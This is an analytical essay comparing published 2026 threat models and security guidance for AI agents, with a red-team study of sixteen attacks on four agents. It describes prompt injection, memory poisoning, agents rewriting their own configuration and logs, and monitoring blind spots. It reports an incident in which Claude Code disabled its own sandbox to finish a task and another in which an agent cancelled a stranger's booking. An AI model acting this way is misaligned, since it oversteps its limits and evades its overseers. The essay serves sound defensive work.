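Older sandboxes have no rule against an agent misusing access it already has, because their makers expected harm to come from programs that broke out. By October 2026, companies, government agencies and researchers had published threat models and guidance about agents. The publishers agree on most of the main points, but few tested their advice.

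### Six documents and the evidence behind them

Anthropic divides the risks into those that come from the user, the model and outside attackers. Misuse by the user includes carelessness, such as running a destructive command without understanding it. Anthropic also names three things to defend, which are the environment, the model and content from outside. Sandboxes and network rules protect the environment by limiting what the agent can reach. Training and classifiers work on the model but affect only what it tends to do. Content from outside needs its own checks because a connector that passed a security review can still deliver a document with hidden instructions. This advice draws on failures in Anthropic's own products, such as the pasted prompt and the Cowork upload, though Anthropic chose which failures to describe.

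NVIDIA wrote its guidance mainly for coding agents and treats injected instructions as the main threat. Its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, considers it mandatory to block connections to unknown destinations, writes outside the project, and any change to the agent's configuration files. It recommends several other controls, including a separate kernel, a sandbox around the whole agent, and a block on reading files outside the project. NVIDIA bases this ranking on the team's experience and gives no test results.

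The broadest guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on May 1. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They support their recommendations with invented scenarios and concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

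OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, released a list for agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 specialists contributed. The ten categories include hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and human approvers misled by confident explanations. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that these risks are not theoretical, and they name an incident for six of the ten. They name none for abuse of identity, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures or misled approvers. The list is useful as a record of what many specialists worry about, but it does not measure how often each risk occurs.

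Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, designs defenses for agents that manage servers through Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. The design assumes that once an injected instruction succeeds, the attacker controls every tool call the agent makes, including what it asks the tool to do. Podala Narasimha analyzes four attacks theoretically and states that no measurements support the framework.

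The sixth document, a paper from May 2026, reports the only systematic test.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a computer, with the language model as an untrusted user, its tools as system calls, and the software that runs the model as the kernel. It argues that this software should stay secure even after someone has misled the model, just as an operating system should stay secure however foolishly a user behaves.

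They tested four open-source agents. OpenClaw is a general assistant that works with the user's files and accounts, IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot is deliberately small, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. The attacker had no direct access to the computer and could only send the agent messages or supply a skill, an add-on containing instructions and sometimes programs. The researchers reset the machine before each attack and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded.

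| What the attack targeted | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's use of tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Files and secrets that a sandbox should protect | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
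| Logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

NemoClaw's sandbox stopped four of the five attacks on protected files and secrets, but none of the five on separation inside the agent. One user could obtain a secret that another had told the agent, because the agent kept both users' data in the same place. Pirch and colleagues conclude that, in addition to isolated tools, agents need separate contexts for separate tasks, narrow permissions and logs that an attacker cannot alter.

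These results apply only indirectly to the developer with the failing test. The researchers left out coding agents, whose makers control them more tightly, and several of the attacks need an agent that serves more than one person. The main tests used an open model, Qwen3.5-122B. When the researchers repeated the attacks with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 on OpenClaw worked without changes, but six of the original seven on IronClaw still did. Pirch and colleagues say that the choice of model makes a negligible difference to a substantial part of the attacks, which is fair for IronClaw but understates how much a better model helped OpenClaw. To save money, they did not adapt the attacks further, so more than five might have worked on OpenClaw if they had.

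### What replaces the five assumptions

The table compares the five assumptions behind older sandboxes with the recommendations in these documents. The pairing is an interpretation, since none of the documents organizes its advice this way.

| Older assumption | Replacement for agents | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| The code inside belongs to a stranger | The agent works for the user, but an attacker may control it, and the user may be deceived or unable to judge a command | Pirch and colleagues and Podala Narasimha on the agent; Anthropic on the user |
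| What matters lies outside the sandbox | Count the files, credentials, memory and logs within the agent's reach as assets | Podala Narasimha, NVIDIA |
| Harm requires crossing the boundary | Limit what the agent can do through each permitted channel | Anthropic, Australian Signals Directorate, Podala Narasimha |
| The operator knows the workload's needs in advance | Start with little access, decide on each new need as it arises, and withdraw the access afterward | NVIDIA, Australian Signals Directorate |
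| The workload cannot influence whoever sets the policy | Keep rules and logs where the agent cannot change them, and expect it to mislead the people who approve its actions | Australian Signals Directorate, NVIDIA, OWASP |

#### A hostile agent and a fallible user

Pirch et al. and Podala Narasimha bring back part of the first assumption by asking defenders to treat the agent as hostile. AWS treated its customers' functions the same way, but it could give a function almost no authority, whereas an agent keeps the user's authority. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, therefore compares an agent to an insider. The comparison is based on the agent's access and skills, and applies equally to an agent that isn't hostile.

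Podala Narasimha's first principle is that the model is not a security boundary. Anthropic agrees that the environment should come first but still counts the model as a layer of defense. The OpenClaw results support Anthropic's view, because a better model stopped 11 attacks that the software let through, but they also show why nobody should rely on the model alone.

The threat models differ more about the user. Anthropic wants the strength of the isolation to match the user's ability to judge what the agent is about to do, and considers needless friction for experts a failure too. NVIDIA expects users to approve exceptions. It also holds them responsible for catching false or manipulated output, which its guidance doesn't cover. Podala Narasimha's list of adversaries includes a user who tries to exceed their own authority, but not an honest user who pastes a stranger's prompt. Anthropic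 has the best evidence on this last case, from the exercise in which an employee ran such a prompt.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a third kind of user, an insider who asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider doesn't have permission to delete the logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them. A rule that the agent should trust whatever the user asks would fail here, as it did with the pasted prompt.

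#### Assets inside the boundary

Podala Narasimha lists five assets to protect: the running systems, the credentials that the agent or its tools can reach, the confidential data its tools can show it, the agent's memory, and the record of who did what. Makers of older sandboxes would have recognized the first two, but the other three exist largely because of the agent.

NVIDIA adds that a long-running sandbox accumulates saved credentials, code from earlier projects and old scripts, all of which an attacker can later use. It suggests creating a new sandbox for each task, or destroying and rebuilding a virtual machine on a schedule, such as weekly. With a weekly schedule, an attacker could still find up to a week's worth of this material.

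NVIDIA makes network limits mandatory but only recommends blocking reads outside the project. This makes sense if the network limits hold, because data the agent cannot send is less dangerous. In Cowork, however, data could leave through an address the proxy had approved. Anthropic's stated principle is stricter: credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it. Claude Code's default settings do not follow it, since they let commands read most of the disk.

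#### Authority through permitted channels

CoSAI illustrates the problem with an incident that ABC Australia reported in August 2026. A consumer agent running on Claude cancelled a stranger's reservation while trying to book a gym class, though the user had not asked it to. The agent was allowed to use the booking service, which didn't check who owned the reservation. No sandbox would have helped, because the agent had a legitimate reason to contact the service. CoSAI concludes that a permission should specify the person, the action, the resource and any conditions.

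Podala Narasimha builds a gateway that checks every tool request. For example, a tool that sets how many copies of a program are running can raise the number from three to five or reduce it to zero, which shuts the program down. A list of approved tools would allow both requests or block both, so the gateway also checks the number. Kubernetes then applies an overlapping rule, which would still hold if an attacker stole a credential and bypassed the gateway.

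The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners name the confused deputy as a main risk and ask that agents get only the privileges each task needs. OWASP's identity category covers agents that reuse, extend or leak access they have inherited, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. For requests made on a user's behalf, Podala Narasimha wants tools to allow only actions that both the user and the agent are permitted to take, which would have protected the firewall logs in the agencies' scenario.

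The agent's connection to the language model is hard to close, and it carries whatever the agent has read. CoSAI tells defenders to treat that connection as a possible leak like any other. Podala Narasimha accepts it as a remaining risk and relies on contracts with the model's provider and on keeping secrets out of what the agent reads. Keeping secrets out is more dependable, because a contract does not prevent an attacker from using the same connection.

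#### Needs that change during a task

Nobody can list in advance everything an agent will need for a task, so someone has to make decisions about access while it works. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the system to check permissions at every request. In their scenario, an agent that handles support tickets gets broad access when it starts. An attacker later takes over a scheduling component, and the old approvals still work. The agencies also want an agent to receive extra rights only for the step that needs them and to lose them as soon as that step ends.

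NVIDIA says that software should never store a user's approval of an exception. If a developer once lets the agent edit the shell's startup file for a good reason, an attacker could later use the stored approval to plant code there.

Requiring human approval leads to more prompts and more approval fatigue. To limit this, NVIDIA would allow routine actions in advance and ask only about rare exceptions. The agencies' examples of actions that need human approval include network egress, which, taken literally, could mean a prompt for every library the agent downloads. Podala Narasimha instead sorts actions by risk and requires approval mostly for those that change live systems. Each approval covers one exact request and then expires. Podala Narasimha proposes counting the approvals this would take, but neither the paper nor the other guidance gives a figure.

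#### Rules the agent cannot change

The threat models agree most strongly that an agent should not control its own limits, and this recommendation also has some of the best evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners forbid agents to change their own privileges, and have the system's designers and operators decide which actions need approval. NVIDIA is stricter about configuration files, which the agent may never edit, even with the user's approval. This prevents a tired user from making an exception.

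Pirch and colleagues made OpenClaw and IronClaw change their own configurations without needing a kernel flaw. They failed with Nanobot and with NemoClaw, which stores its configuration in a container image that the agent cannot modify. CoSAI also cites a March 2026 report by Ona in which Claude Code, again without needing a kernel flaw, turned off its own sandbox because the sandbox was blocking its task.

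An agent may also influence the policy by persuading a person. OWASP's ten risks, as described by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, include polished explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. Podala Narasimha would show the approver the exact request, a preview of its effects, and the reason for the action. If the agent wrote that reason, an attacker could have shaped it. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its auto mode classifier. It might also be safer for human approvers to look at the action before reading the agent's reasons.

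### Instructions that stay in memory

Deleting the sandbox after each task does not necessarily delete what the agent remembers. According to Anthropic, a growing share of what an agent reads persists between sessions, including the product's own memory, project instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents. The agent loads this material each time it starts, so a single instruction injected through a bug report, for example, can take effect many times, long after the report is closed. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) identifies the core problem as an agent that carries untrusted input forward.

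Suppose a bug report leads the developer's agent to save a note that an outside server is the project's official source for libraries. The agent fixes the test correctly, and nothing looks wrong. A month later, the developer asks the agent to update a library, and it trusts the note. The request is legitimate, the sandbox is fresh, and the only text from a stranger in the new session is in the agent's own notes.

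Pirch and colleagues overwrote the memory of all three agents to which the test applied. A skill's program could write directly to the memory files, so the attack did not depend on making the agent believe something false. When OpenClaw ran on GPT-5.5, it did not carry out the unmodified attack, but a skill's program could still write to the files.

Anthropic expects agents to need classifiers that inspect this material at the start of a session. Podala Narasimha would add controls earlier, when the agent saves a memory. Each memory would carry a record of its source and how far to trust it, and anything from an untrusted tool would need review before the agent could save it. The system would also keep earlier versions, so an administrator could restore one from before an attack. NVIDIA forbids the agent to edit instruction files.

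NVIDIA's ban is the easiest to enforce because it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. But it covers only some of the places where agents keep notes, and it prevents the agent from recording useful facts about the project in those files. Podala Narasimha's records would let the agent save more of those facts, but only if the records stay accurate after the agent summarizes several sources. A classifier interferes least with the agent's work but will sometimes miss an attack. None of these proposals includes a measurement of how many harmful memories it would stop.

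### When one agent trusts another

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this risk with a purchasing agent. A company gives it broad access to contracts, email and payments, and over time other agents come to accept its output without question. An attacker who then takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

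The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys, prove its identity in every exchange, and appear in a register of approved agents. Podala Narasimha asks for much the same. These measures stop impostors, the danger in OWASP's category for messages between agents. They do less when the real agent passes on an injected instruction, because a valid key identifies the sender of a message but not the source of its contents.

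To handle untrusted text, Podala Narasimha borrows the separation used in CaMeL. A reader agent with no network access processes the text, and a planner receives its summary as quoted material. The gateway still checks the planner's next actions, in case the summary has led to a wrong one. To limit the damage, CoSAI lets an agent that delegates work pass on no more authority than it has, and the request should fail if a service cannot enforce a narrower limit.

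The agencies also recommend that agents check one another's output and that several agents approve a moderately important action before it goes ahead. This fits poorly with the rest of the advice, because agents that run the same model and read the same bug report may all make the same mistake. Checking critical points against multiple sources, which the agencies recommend separately, would catch some of these mistakes. Anthropic warns against trusting a helper agent's report more than the material it came from. By the same reasoning, agreement among several such agents should count for little unless they reached it independently.

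The evidence on all of this is thin. The purchasing agent is a hypothetical example, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues name no incident for spoofed messages or cascading failures. In the closest test, by Pirch and colleagues, one skill read data that another had stored. This succeeded on all three agents to which it applied, but both skills were in the same agent.

### Isolation that hides the agent from monitoring

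Many companies run endpoint detection software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious activity and report it to a security team. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, this software could detect that the virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. The logs can help a company work out what it lost, but they come too late to stop a private key from being leaked.

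The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that an agent's tools may act outside the monitored area. They ask for monitoring of everything the agent does, including its internal reasoning. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended live monitoring, along with a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

Podala Narasimha proposes running the sandbox under gVisor or in a small virtual machine, with a monitor in the host's kernel that can kill a sandboxed process if it opens a forbidden file. These two measures partly conflict. A second kernel handles the program's system calls, so the host's monitor mostly observes the activity of gVisor or the virtual machine, as Cowork's customers discovered. Podala Narasimha does not explain how the monitor would observe activity inside the sandbox. A monitor within the sandbox could observe more of it, but an attacker who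 took over the sandbox's kernel could disable that monitor.

The sandbox boundary is a better place to watch. CoSAI asks for an alert whenever the sandbox refuses something, such as a connection or a request for a credential. Podala Narasimha likewise considers a sudden rise in refusals a strong sign of an injection. A proxy outside the sandbox can report refusals even when the sandbox hides all other activity. But refusals reveal only attacks that a rule blocks, and no rule blocked the upload from Cowork. CoSAI also points out that the affected organizations did not notice Claude's unauthorized access during Anthropic's tests.

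An attacker may also try to remove the evidence. Pirch and colleagues altered the logs of three of the four agents. To prevent this, the agencies want agents to have no write access to logs and want a person to review any request to delete them. CoSAI also wants each log entry linked cryptographically to the previous one, so that a reader can detect changes without trusting whoever stores the log.

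Pirch and colleagues warn that logs can contain sensitive data and recommend choosing carefully what to record, whereas the agencies want nearly everything logged. If the developer's agent opened the cloud credentials file and the log kept a full copy of what it read, an attacker could steal the credentials from the log too.

### A threat model for the failing test

The table applies these requirements to the developer whose agent must fix a test and open a pull request. It assumes a microVM and a credential proxy, and adapts advice written partly for larger systems.

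| Question | Answer for this task | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection? | The project's code, the login for the code host, the cloud credentials, the agent's memory and the logs | Podala Narasimha |
| Where could harm start? | With a stranger's bug report or library, a prompt that someone persuades the developer to paste, or a mistake by the model | Anthropic, Podala Narasimha |
| What can an attacker do? | Choose every command the agent runs | Pirch and colleagues, Podala Narasimha |
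| What does the developer have to trust? | The microVM's isolation, the proxy and the code host, but not the model, its notes or the project's settings | Podala Narasimha |
| What can the agent use? | The project folder, the language model, a few download sites, and a login for one repository that it cannot read | NVIDIA, Australian Signals Directorate |
| Who can allow more? | The developer, for one exact action at a time, but never for changes to the agent's configuration | NVIDIA, Podala Narasimha |
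| What lasts until the next task? | Notes the developer has reviewed, while the microVM is new each time | Podala Narasimha, NVIDIA |
| How would anyone notice an attack? | Through logs kept outside the microVM and alerts when the proxy refuses a request | CoSAI, Australian Signals Directorate |
| What risk remains? | A harmful change or a secret in a permitted pull request | Podala Narasimha |

The developer still has to decide whether the agent may open the pull request without asking. Podala Narasimha's rules allow it because a person reviews the change before it becomes part of the project. That review can stop bad code, provided no automatic build runs it first, but it comes too late for a secret, which anyone who can see the pull request can read as soon as it opens. The agencies ask for human approval where an error would be costly or hard to reverse, and publishing a secret is both.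 The developer should therefore check the change before the agent sends it, or have the proxy search it for known secrets.

The agencies and Anthropic would also disagree about whether to give an agent this task at all. Fixing a test in a public project probably meets the agencies' standard of low-risk, non-sensitive work. Working on private company code may not, especially on a laptop that also holds cloud credentials. Anthropic says its own developers now routinely give agents enough access to take down an internal service, and argues that the downside of not using agents grows as they become more capable. Neither side offers figures that would settle the disagreement. Removing the cloud credentials and limiting the login to one repository would bring the task closer to what the agencies accept. This would be little inconvenience to the developer, because fixing the test doesn't require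 the cloud credentials or access to other repositories.

Podala Narasimha says that the control against subtly harmful code changes is the quality of the review, while NVIDIA leaves the problem to the user. The reviewer would be better prepared if the pull request stated that an agent wrote the change after reading a stranger's bug report.
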